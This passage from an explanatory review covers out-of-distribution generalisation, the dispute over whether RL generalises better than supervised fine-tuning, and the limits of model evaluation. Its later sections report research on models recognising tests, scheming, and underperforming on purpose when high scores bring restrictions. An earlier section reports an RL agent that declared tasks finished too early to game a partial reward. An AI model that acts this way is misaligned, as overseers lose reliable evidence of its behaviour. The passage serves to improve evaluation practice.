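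A score of 95% would be strong evidence that the model can solve tasks designed to be new to it, but weaker evidence that the tasks were still new when the model took the test. If scores rise in the months after a benchmark's release, the cause could be better general reasoning or training on similar games, which any developer can build once the format is public. Keeping the environments secret prevents training on copies of them, but not training on similar games (domain contamination).

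### Whether new combinations count

A model may have seen photos of dogs, and both photos and sketches of cats, but no sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this case in 2023 and left open whether CLIP can combine what it has learned about dogs and about sketches to recognise a sketch of a dog. People also disagree about whether such a sketch would be out-of-distribution for the model.

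Recognising a sketch of a dog is arguably in-distribution even if the model was trained on no sketches of dogs, because sketches of cats, horses and chairs show how sketching changes the look of an object. Similarly, the web contains thousands of texts about one subject in the style of another, and a sonnet about tax law is one more of the same kind. A harder test would require a concept or rule that the model cannot assemble from familiar ones. A board game that mixes the moves of chess and draughts doesn't require this, but a game in which the players' moves rewrite the rules might. If we call the sonnet OOD generalisation, we may wrongly conclude that the model could also handle that game.

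The argument for calling a new combination of familiar elements out-of-distribution is that otherwise almost nothing would be. Every English text is a new arrangement of familiar letters, and most inventions combine existing ideas. If any recombination can count as in-distribution, people can classify each success as in-distribution and each failure as out-of-distribution after seeing the result. The claim that models fail outside their training distribution would then be impossible to test, as it is when OOD is defined as whatever a model gets wrong. A failure might also have another cause, such as a prompt that did not make clear what the user wanted.

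In terms of probability, the second side is right. A sketch of a dog has probability zero under the training distribution, even though dogs and sketches are both common in it. But the first side is right that this does not make the sketch unpredictable. Take 100 objects and 10 styles, which have 1,000 combinations. A training set with photos of every object, plus one object in the nine other styles, covers 109 of them. Suppose that the quantity to predict is the sum of a number for the object and a number for the style, $v(o,s) = a_o + b_s$. If the one object is a cat, then

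$$v(\text{dog}, \text{sketch}) = v(\text{dog}, \text{photo}) + v(\text{cat}, \text{sketch}) - v(\text{cat}, \text{photo}),$$

and the same calculation gives the other 890 missing combinations. Without a rule of this kind, all 891 missing values could be anything. Success on new combinations therefore depends on an assumption about how the parts combine, much as the guarantee by Aaronson and colleagues depends on an assumption about which features matter.

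So it is more useful to specify, before the test, which parts the model has seen, which combinations it has not, and how the parts are supposed to combine. This is hard for a model trained on the web. Hupkes and colleagues found that researchers mostly test the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways with artificially generated data. They found no studies of it in which the shift lay between pretraining and the next stage of training. The CLIP experiments come close, because networks that had seen more photos needed fewer renditions, as one would expect if they combined objects from photos with styles from renditions. But the added renditions may also have shown the tested objects.

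A small model would allow a cleaner test. One could remove every story with a talking dog from TinyStories, keep the stories about other talking animals and about dogs that do not talk, and retrain the network with several seeds. If the retrained networks continued stories about talking dogs as well as networks trained on the full collection did, they would have handled a combination that was certainly missing from their training data.

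## A disputed result: whether reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further for particular tasks. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked answers. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) concluded that only RL produces skills that carry over to changed tasks. The title became a popular slogan. Several later studies tested the claim and mostly got the same measurements, but explained them differently.

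### How the two methods learn

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. SFT takes a worked answer $y^*$ for each question and minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(y^* \mid x)].$$

RL samples $y$ from the model itself, gives it a reward $r(x,y)$, and maximises the expected reward.

The difference matters when a question has several correct answers. Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the worked answer is $(10 \times 3) - (6 \div 1)$. The formula $(3 \times 10 - 6) \times 1$ is also correct. RL rewards both formulas, but SFT makes the second less likely, because raising the probability of one answer lowers that of the others.

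RL is limited in a different way, because it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. This is why it often follows a first round of SFT. GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers to the same question. It weights each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight are correct, the correct ones get a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

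### The original experiment

Chu and colleagues used two tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In the card game, the model had to make 24 from four playing cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the OOD test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. Under this rule, the answer above for an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king is wrong, and $(6 \times (13-1)) \div 3$ is right. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through real streets. It gave turns as compass directions in training ("north") and as relative directions in the test ("left").

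Other tests changed the images but kept the rules the same. Models trained on black cards were tested on red ones, and models trained on routes in New York were tested on 18 routes in nine cities.

Chu and colleagues started every run from the same checkpoint, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after some SFT. They then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

| What changed in the test | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
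|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Form of directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Form of directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT lowered every score and RL raised every score, but some of these differences are more convincing than others. In the last row, RL raised the score from 3 to 14 of the 18 routes, while SFT lowered it by only one route, from 3 to 2. On the card values, RL gained only about 3 points. If there were 234 test hands, as in a later study of the same game, the standard error of that difference would also be about 3 points. SFT's drop on the changed directions is far too large to be this kind of noise.

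The directions rows show the accuracy of individual steps, which can be much higher than the accuracy of whole routes. With images, neither method completed more than 1% of the routes under the new rule.

Chu and colleagues themselves reported two limits of RL. When they skipped the initial SFT, every RL run on the text card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no useful reward. RL also failed to restore the performance of a checkpoint that had been through too much SFT. To test whether poor data explained the failure of SFT, they trained on examples that included mistakes and corrections. Performance on the changed card values still fell, and they attributed the problem to SFT itself rather than to its data. The later studies mainly dispute this explanation.

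### A prompt that never changed

Face cards counted as 10 in every training prompt for the card game, so the rules "use the values in the prompt" and "always count face cards as 10" fitted the data equally well. The fixed instruction created the same ambiguity as the red pixel in the earlier example.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether SFT models had learned the second kind of rule. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and then had to use numbers or letters instead.

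SFT failed much as Chu and colleagues had found. On the changed instructions, accuracy usually rose briefly and then fell to near zero. Lin and colleagues then kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones. On this fake version of Sokoban, Qwen's success rate was 93% and Llama's was 90%, close to their scores on the original task. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the new commands. Llama did the same in the card game, where it scored 0% when face cards counted as 5 and 68% on the fake version. Qwen scored 23% under the new rule and only 1% on the fake version, so following the old rule does not explain its errors in the card game.

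The proposed remedy was to vary the prompts. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words and explained them in the prompt. In the card game, they trained with several sets of face-card values. Separately, they tried worked answers that included the reasoning steps. These are the success rates for Qwen:

| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, numbers as commands | Face cards count as 7 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 |
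|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 25% | 6% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 70% | 7% |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 87% | 80% |

Varied prompts solved the problem in Sokoban. Lin and colleagues write that this remedy also resolves the failures that Chu and colleagues reported, but in their own figures for the card game, varied prompts alone raised accuracy on the original test (last column) only from 6% to 7%. That test requires the model both to follow a new instruction and to calculate with numbers above 10, which never occurred in training. Worked answers with reasoning raised accuracy on this test much more, even without varied prompts.

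The comparison with RL was not equal either. The worked answers with reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had been through RL on the same task, so the SFT models were imitating an RL-trained model. The comparison included no RL run with varied prompts. Each method's checkpoint was chosen by its average score on the tests, a form of oracle selection. RL also worked badly for Llama on Sokoban, with only 43% success on the original commands, so beating it there is weak evidence that SFT is as good as well-tuned RL.

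### The checkpoint from which RL starts

Chu and colleagues compared further SFT with RL from a single starting point. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the comparison from many starting points. They used the card game and the navigation task, and added a test in which models trained to find the rank of a matrix had to compute a determinant. They trained the same Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B.

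The same gap in favour of RL appeared at the end of SFT. But OOD accuracy had peaked early in SFT and then fallen while in-domain accuracy kept rising. In one SFT run on the card game, accuracy under the original rule rose from 25% at checkpoint 100 to 76% at checkpoint 1,200, while accuracy under the new rule fell from 16% to 5%. The in-domain loss was still improving, so the fall could not be detected from it.

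They then started RL from different SFT checkpoints, and report results from 16 of them for Qwen in the card game. RL raised OOD accuracy by 1.3 to 5.6 points when it started from the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it by up to 9.4 points when it started from the three earlier and five later ones. With 234 test hands, most of these changes are too small to be convincing individually. But the gains all come from neighbouring checkpoints, which chance would rarely produce.

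The limits fit the way RL learns, because early checkpoints solve too few problems to earn useful rewards. Jin and colleagues estimate that, for Llama, RL helped only when the starting model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems of the type used in training.

They conclude that RL mainly restores what later SFT destroyed and rarely exceeds the best SFT checkpoint. In the Qwen experiment, the best scores before and after RL were both 19.7%. However, they found the best SFT checkpoint by oracle selection, so RL from a later checkpoint may still be better in practice.

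Jin and colleagues also ran SFT and then RL on mathematics, and tested the models on other subjects, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average OOD score fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and recovered to 54.6 after RL. For a 3-billion-parameter version, it fell from 46.4 to 42.0 and then rose to 43.6. The "best SFT checkpoint" has the same scores as the model before fine-tuning, so SFT never improved the OOD average in this experiment. This supports the first half of the slogan more than the word "forgetting" might suggest.

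RL without prior SFT could also harm performance outside mathematics, so RL does not always generalise. After 400 steps of RL alone, Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics scores rose slightly, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 33.9 to 15.2 and its safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5.

### More worked answers, from better sources

RL also usually trains a model on more attempts at each problem than SFT does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, using eight generated answers per question for RL and one answer per question for ordinary SFT. They also tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task, from science to planning. RL raised the average score on the mathematics tests from 42.7 to 50.9, and on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

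They first gave SFT one correct answer per question, either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the model they had just trained with RL. With either set of answers, SFT about matched RL at mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. Answers from the RL-trained model worked better than those from Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 70% from the RL-trained model worked best.

They then increased the amount of data:

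1. Matching the number of correct answers that RL had produced gave about 39,000 examples. This brought SFT close to RL on the other tasks.
2. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers matched the total number of attempts. SFT then did about as well as RL, possibly because wrong answers can still contain useful steps.
3. Taking 90% of this larger set from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B made SFT slightly better than RL.

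The usual comparison gives SFT much less data than RL, which explains a good part of the gap between them. But the best recipe still starts by training a model with RL, and a developer who has that model gains little by using it to train another one to the same level.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. SFT on one answer per question from the RL-trained model scored 58.0 on a planning benchmark, above RL's 50.1, but 19.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, far below RL's 45.7. SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would give roughly 10. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to answer in the format the scoring rule required. Part of RL's advantage may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

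Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in the training answers, and found that larger sets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on larger sets also used these methods more often on MMLU-Pro.

They also prove a version of this for a very simple network with one attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each relying on a different clue, and the OOD test shows only one clue. RL learns to use all the clues equally, and its error shrinks as $1/K^3$ whichever clue appears. SFT does as well only on answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of its examples for the question. On answers that make up at most $1/K$ of them, it is correct with probability at most one half. This result favours RL when the data are narrow, but the proof lets RL optimise the exact expected reward, whereas in practice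 RL cannot reward a method that the model never tries.

### When RL made generalisation worse

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, found a case in which RL improved in-domain scores but harmed generalisation. They trained Qwen3-8B on artificial tasks that it carried out by typing commands into a computer, and tested it on public benchmarks. After SFT on about 13,600 examples from a few similar sources, RL raised the model's scores on tasks like those used in training but lowered its benchmark scores.

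Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reward, which was half the share of automatic checks that the model passed, plus a bonus of 0.5 for passing all of them. A model that has passed eight of ten checks gets 0.4 if it stops. If continuing gives it a 30% chance of passing all ten but otherwise leaves it passing none, its expected reward is 0.3, so it does better by leaving the task unfinished. If only complete success were rewarded, it would get nothing for stopping. They did see the model declare tasks finished too early. Some of the checks were also faulty.

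After SFT on about 78,000 more varied examples, RL improved the benchmark scores with either kind of reward. This set was both larger and more varied than the narrow one, so a separate experiment with cleaner training tasks compared the narrow set with an equally large sample of the varied one. The two models scored about the same before RL, but the one trained on varied data scored much higher afterwards. So the narrowness of the SFT data, and not only its size, seems to limit what RL can achieve.

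### What was reproduced and what was reinterpreted

All these studies call a test OOD if it differs from the fine-tuning data, but the differences range from a renamed command to a new subject.

| Study | What differs in the OOD test | SFT's weakness | RL's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Names of commands, values of cards, harder puzzles | Reproduced with a fixed prompt and answers only | Gone when SFT has varied prompts and reasoning |
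| Jin and colleagues | The rules, a related matrix problem, other subjects | Reproduced late in SFT | Present at the end of SFT, mostly gone against the best earlier checkpoint |
| Hou and colleagues | Reasoning outside mathematics | Reproduced with one answer per question | Gone when SFT has as many answers as RL |
| Yao and colleagues | Public benchmarks instead of artificial tasks | Narrow SFT limits later RL | Reversed after narrow SFT with partial rewards |

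The original measurements hold up fairly well. SFT on narrow data with short answers does badly when the instructions change, and RL from a suitable checkpoint does better. The broader claim that these are fixed properties of the two methods did not reproduce. Better data removed most of SFT's weakness, and RL lowered OOD scores when the starting model or the reward was unsuitable.

All of the tests may resemble data the model saw in pretraining. Web pages about card games often count a king as 13. In the text version of the navigation task, the checkpoint that Chu and colleagues used as the starting point for both methods already chose 80.8% of its turns correctly with relative directions. More SFT reduced this to 1.3%, so the model lost an existing ability, which is a different problem from failing to learn a new one.

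### The best case for RL

Defenders of the original claim can point out that in the experiments of Chu and colleagues, RL improved under the new rule even though it too was trained on a fixed prompt. For SFT to do the same, somebody had to foresee which part of the prompt would change and vary it in advance. Developers often cannot do this, so a method that generalises without such preparation is valuable even if SFT can match it with ideal data. The best SFT results of Lin and colleagues and of Hou and colleagues also relied on answers from RL-trained models, so they do little to show that RL is unnecessary.

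Other research supports the claim. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Huan and colleagues in which RL on mathematics improved performance on other kinds of task, while SFT often hurt performance outside reasoning. They also describe a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that RL causes less forgetting because it keeps the model closer to its starting point. This is plausible because RL learns from answers the model already produces, while SFT can train it to imitate very different ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has the advantage in models that read images and text, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data.

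This is a good argument for using RL when the training data are narrow and the reward is reliable. It is weaker evidence that RL itself generalises better, because RL usually gets more attempts per question and learns from the model's own attempts rather than somebody else's worked answers. A fairer test would give both methods the same varied prompts and the same number of answers per question, take SFT's answers from a source that had not been through RL, and choose every checkpoint without looking at the OOD scores.

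## What an evaluation of a large model can show about its use

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to list the diagnoses in radiology reports, and the model scored 90% on a public test of this task. To expect the model to do nearly as well on its own reports, the hospital has to make several assumptions. Each problem of definition or reproduction makes at least one of them doubtful.

Let $S(D, c)$ be the model's long-run average score on new questions from a distribution $D$ under conditions $c$, which include the prompt, the tools and anything else around the question that could influence the answer. Write $T$ and $c_T$ for the questions and conditions of the test, and $U$ and $c_U$ for those in use. If the measured score is $m$, then

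$$m - S(U,c_U) = \bigl[m - S(T,c_T)\bigr] + \bigl[S(T,c_T) - S(U,c_T)\bigr] + \bigl[S(U,c_T) - S(U,c_U)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of luck and of the model's earlier exposure to the questions, the second is the effect of different questions, and the third is the effect of different conditions. In an invented example, the model's score falls from 90% to 84% on new questions of the same kind, to 75% on the hospital's own reports, and to 70% when the hospital's own prompt and software are also used. These gaps of 6, 9 and 5 points add up to 20. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that every assumption was right.

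The score must also measure what the hospital needs, and a claim that one method beats another requires a fair comparison.

| Assumption | What can make it false | What one can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat of the evaluation would give about the same score | Random word choice, few questions | The true score lies somewhere in a wide range |
| The questions are new to the model | Copies of them, or many similar questions, in the training data | The model can answer questions of a kind it has practised |
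| Users' questions resemble the test's in every way that affects the model | A test labelled "OOD" without a named shift, or results that differ between test sets | The model copes with the shift in this one test |
| The score measures what users need | An average that hides a bad hospital, or a scoring rule that rejects correct answers | The model meets the benchmark's own criterion |
| The model behaves in use as it does in the test | A different prompt or harness, or signs that it is a test | The model can behave this way |
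| The better score comes from the better method | Unequal tuning, too few reruns | One trained model beat another |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. It lists three limits of such tests. First, many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, for example because a model can use a shortcut to pick the right multiple-choice answer. Second, benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. Third, no set of tests can cover every way a model might fail. For instance, putting a harmful request in the past tense can get round a model's safety training.

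Their best example of a benchmark poorly predicting how models behave in use is a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. So a benchmark can fail to show which of two models is better for a particular use.

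### Capability tests and safety tests

If a model solves a new problem in a test, it can solve such problems under at least some conditions. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or harness. Bengio and colleagues also describe experiments in which models did worse than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A buyer should therefore worry mostly about scores that are too high, while somebody looking for dangerous abilities should worry mostly about scores that are too low.

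Safety tests often have to support a claim that something will rarely or never happen, which takes much more evidence. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test requests. Even if these are a random sample of what users will send, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 0.3%, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. At a million requests a day, that rate would produce 3,000 harmful answers daily.

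However, test requests are rarely a random sample of use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that safety testing relies on the implicit assumption that risk is no higher in use than in the test. This is false if something that triggers bad behaviour is rare in testing and common in use, as when developers test a self-driving car where it hardly ever snows and sell it where it often does. If the trigger occurs in 0.1% of test cases, a test of 500 cases has a 61% chance of not including it. The system could then pass every test case and still fail in 10% of real cases, if the trigger occurs in that many.

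Testers can make the assumption more plausible by testing under worse conditions than normal, for example by asking experts to attack the model. If the experts get harmful answers in only 2% of attempts, ordinary users will probably get them less often. But an extreme test is easier for the model to distinguish from ordinary use.

### When a model can recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested rather than in real use. The term doesn't have to imply consciousness. The pneumonia network that could identify the hospital from an X-ray had a similar ability, and it probably used the hospital to predict the disease. A language model can likewise treat testing and real use as two domains and behave differently in each. Moving it from testing to use is then a distribution shift, even if the questions stay the same.

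When a model responds differently to the same task in a test and in ordinary use, its inputs have shifted, because it receives the context along with the task. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) does not count this as distribution shift, because the task is the same and only the response differs. The shift is unusual mainly in that a larger test set doesn't help, because every question in it may carry the same signs of being a test.

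Training can make models more likely to recognise that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, on training models not to scheme (pursue hidden goals by deception). The training reduced covert misbehaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, which can include knowing that they are in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite Anthropic research that found internal signs of this recognition on about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

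They define the *Evaluation Differential* as

$$\text{ED} = p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{use}},$$

where the two terms are the rates of some behaviour in contexts that look like tests and in contexts that look like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the acceptable limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests an ED of −20 points, the rate in use is 25%, so the model passes the test and breaks the limit in use.

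An average over both kinds of context cannot show whether a model's misbehaviour depends on the context. Suppose one model always misbehaves in one context and never in the other, while a second misbehaves half the time in both. Over an equal mixture of the two contexts, both models misbehave at a rate of 50%, and adding more cases does not change this. To tell the models apart, evaluators have to report the rate for each context separately.

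A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently. In the work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they inserted such reasoning. At least part of the improvement from the training therefore seems to depend on the model recognising the test. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who changed models' internal awareness of tests and found effects that differed between models in both direction and size. A tester therefore can't assume that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, or correct all scores by a fixed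 amount.

Measuring whether a model recognises a test is also difficult. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared two measures in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The first, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity, separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. The second was whether a model's answer contained a statement suggesting awareness, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers did not. The two measures hardly agreed on which questions the models had recognised. Their correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction in the internal activity correlated better with the statements than the classifier did. Chats and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, so the classifier may have detected those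 differences rather than recognition of a test.

Low rates of stated awareness are therefore only mildly reassuring. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes hazardous tasks for robots, found that models said they were being tested in 299 to 365 of 2,326 episodes, depending on the labelling model and its instructions. The rate was zero or close to it for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2. These models may not have recognised the tests, or may have done so without saying it. High rates are a more obvious problem. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

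The most direct check is to give the model the same tasks in a test and in a context like real use, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Detecting a large difference takes few cases. With 100 cases in each context, a difference between 5% and 25% is about four standard errors, but telling 0.1% from 0.2% with a power of 80% takes over 23,000 cases in each. The harder problem is making the imitation of real use convincing. If the model recognises it, the comparison is only between two tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend treating the claim about use as undetermined if nobody can construct a defensible imitation. This is stricter than current practice, but it seems right for behaviour that a model could suppress during a test.

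### Evaluation without labelled test data

To evaluate a model's capabilities, a hospital can avoid many of these assumptions by testing the model on the hospital's own reports, if somebody labels them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also covers methods for evaluating a model without labels or without any test data.

One way to estimate a model's error rate on unlabelled data uses the model's confidence. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of held-out reports from its training hospitals, and 10% of its answers there have a confidence below 0.6. If 25% of its answers at a new hospital are below 0.6, the method predicts an error rate of 25%. This works only if confidence is related to accuracy in the same way at the new hospital as at the training hospitals. A model that diagnoses collapsed lungs by the chest tube used to treat them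 may be very confident and wrong about every patient whose collapsed lung is untreated.

A second approach uses agreement between models, which requires no labels. Across many models, the line relating in-domain to OOD agreement is often nearly the same as the line relating in-domain to OOD accuracy. If models that agree on 90% of the old reports agree on 80% of the new ones, a model with 90% accuracy on the old reports should have about 80% on the new ones. The method can fail where accuracy doesn't follow a line, as with the tumour images. It can also fail when two models use the same shortcut, because they can agree on the same wrong answers.

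Other methods measure how far the inputs have moved from the training data, so they can't detect a change in which label goes with which input. Such changes were common in WHYSHIFT, a benchmark of tabular data that the survey describes. Yu, Liu and colleagues note that most prediction methods implicitly assume covariate shift and that few papers identify which kinds of shift their method can handle.

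With no test data at all, one can only examine the model and its training data. For example, one can ask how small a change in the distribution would raise the error to an unacceptable level $t$:

$$I_t = \inf_Q \bigl\{ D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \ge t \bigr\}.$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A user may find it easier to name an unacceptable error rate than a set of possible test distributions. But if answers are either right or wrong, the smallest change that reaches that rate only makes the inputs that the model gets wrong more common. Raising the error rate from 5% to 20% means making those inputs four times as common, so all models with a 5% error rate get the same result. The method also excludes new kinds of input, such as images from a new scanner, because the divergence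 is infinite for any $Q$ that includes inputs with probability zero under $P$.

Yu, Liu and colleagues argue that evaluation should show where a model works, not only whether it generalises. This is useful to a hospital, for example, because a model that is 95% accurate on chest X-ray reports and 60% accurate on brain scan reports may be worth using for chest X-rays, but an overall score of 80% would not show either figure.

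### Test sets that people use only once

A labelled test set gives its best evidence the first time somebody uses it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.8 points, so if the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will score about 83.3%. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the developer could still report a gain of two or three points that would disappear on new questions.

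New questions from the same source correct for this kind of luck, but not for tuning to the source itself. If researchers repeatedly change a method until it works in Indiana, they are using Indiana for model selection. A new sample of patients from there no longer tests whether the method works at an unknown hospital, so they need to test it at another one.

The best solution is to keep several test sets in reserve and use each for one final comparison. This is expensive, and it makes progress harder to follow, because a higher score next year may only mean that next year's questions are easier. Reusing some old questions would help to compare the two sets, but those questions would no longer be new. Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully solve the problem for large models either, since a company receives them when its model is tested, as happens with ARC-AGI-3. Publishing a test set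 makes the problem worse. ObjectNet used new photos so that no earlier model could have trained on them, but Yu, Liu and colleagues warn that later training collections may include them.

Goel, writing as shash42 in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, goes further and calls static benchmarks "dead", even those that regularly get new questions. He argues that developers no longer need the test questions to create suitable training data, because a description of the distribution is enough. This is a serious objection to using benchmarks as evidence of general ability. It matters less to the hospital, which gets what it wanted if training on thousands of artificial reports teaches the model to read real ones.

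### Three views on what to do with the term

One view is that researchers should agree on a formal definition for each class of problem. For medical images, this could be the worst-domain risk over all hospitals with certain scanners and the same labelling rules. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, takes a similar approach to deep learning theory, tracking what each theory describes, assumes and leaves out. Formal definitions make theorems possible and let people compare results directly. But somebody has to decide which hospitals count, and developers may then focus on those hospitals and neglect the rest. If a model's training data are secret, outsiders can't check whether a test meets a definition that refers to those data.

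Another view is that researchers should drop the term and name the shift. "Accuracy fell by 8 points on reports from a hospital with a different reporting style" is more informative than "accuracy fell out of distribution", and it doesn't suggest a general conclusion. Farquhar and Gal's template serves the same purpose. The main drawback is that researchers can name only the differences they know about, so anyone who overlooked the metal markers on the X-rays would not have listed them. Dropping the term would also make it harder to find related work, or to ask whether some models cope better with many kinds of shift.

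Goel sees generalisation as a matter of degree, depending on how far a question is from the training data and how much the model trained on similar ones. This fits the experiments by Long and colleagues and by Suresh and colleagues, where increasing the shift changed the results gradually. It also avoids arguments about whether a sketch of a dog is "really" out-of-distribution. However, it requires a measure of distance, and no single measure suits every task. One pixel can be irrelevant or decisive, and a query far from the training data can be easy if the pattern repeats. Evaluators without access to the training data can only guess the distance.

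Naming the shift is the best starting point, because the other two views also depend on it. A formal definition has to specify which distributions count, and measuring a distance requires specifying what is changing. A researcher who has named the shift can vary its size, for example from 5% to 75% of words with typos, or prove a guarantee for all shifts of that kind. Keeping "out-of-distribution" in the title does little harm once the shift has been named.

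### A minimum report for an OOD claim

Suppose a paper reports that "our method gains 3 points OOD" for a language model that lists diagnoses from radiology reports. The table shows seven things the paper should state. The details in it are invented.

| Item | What to state | The invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | The training stage and data from which the test differs | Fine-tuning reports from two hospitals, with unknown pretraining data |
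| Kind of shift | What changed and what stayed the same | A third hospital with another writing style but the same labelling rules |
| Success criterion | The score, the cases it covers and the level that is good enough | Average accuracy of 81%, against 78% for ordinary fine-tuning, with no required level |
| Model selection | The data for choosing settings and checkpoints, and each method's tuning budget | Held-out reports from the two training hospitals, 20 settings per method |
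| Number of runs | Runs per method, what varied between them, and the spread | Three fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model, with a standard deviation of 5 points |
| Number of test sets | How many, who chose them, and how often anyone used them before | One, not used before |
| Contamination check | What the researchers looked for, and in which data | No copies of the test reports in the fine-tuning data |

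The narrowest reading is that the three models from the new method scored 3 points higher, on average, than the three from ordinary fine-tuning. This reading holds because the comparison has no obvious unfairness. Both methods were tuned equally, and nobody used the test hospital's labels to select a model.

The results don't support the claim that the method produces better models for this hospital, because with this spread, reliably detecting a 3-point gain would take about 44 runs per method. If the researchers did those runs and still found the gain, it would apply only to this pretrained model.

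There is also no evidence that the method helps at new hospitals in general, since only one was tested. Suppose the researchers added enough runs and tested the method at 12 randomly chosen hospitals, and it did better at 10 of them. If the method were equally likely to help or harm at each hospital, a result at least that good would occur about 2% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of a benefit at most hospitals of this kind, though two of the 12 would still have done better without it.

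Testing the model on reports from more hospitals wouldn't establish that it can handle reports unlike any in its training data. The pretraining data may include thousands of reports in the third hospital's style, and the researchers searched only the fine-tuning data. To establish that, they would have to inspect the pretraining data or repeat the experiment with a model whose data they know.

Whether a hospital should use the method depends on its requirements. If it needs 90% accuracy, neither method is accurate enough, and the 3-point difference between them doesn't matter.

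A paper that makes a safety claim, such as that its method reduces deception by 3 points, should also report the rate of deception in contexts that resemble real use and any signs that the model recognised the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend also reporting the tools available to the model, the exact model version and the date of access, because a developer can update a model without announcing it. Without a comparison between test and use, the results support only the claim that deception fell by 3 points in the test.
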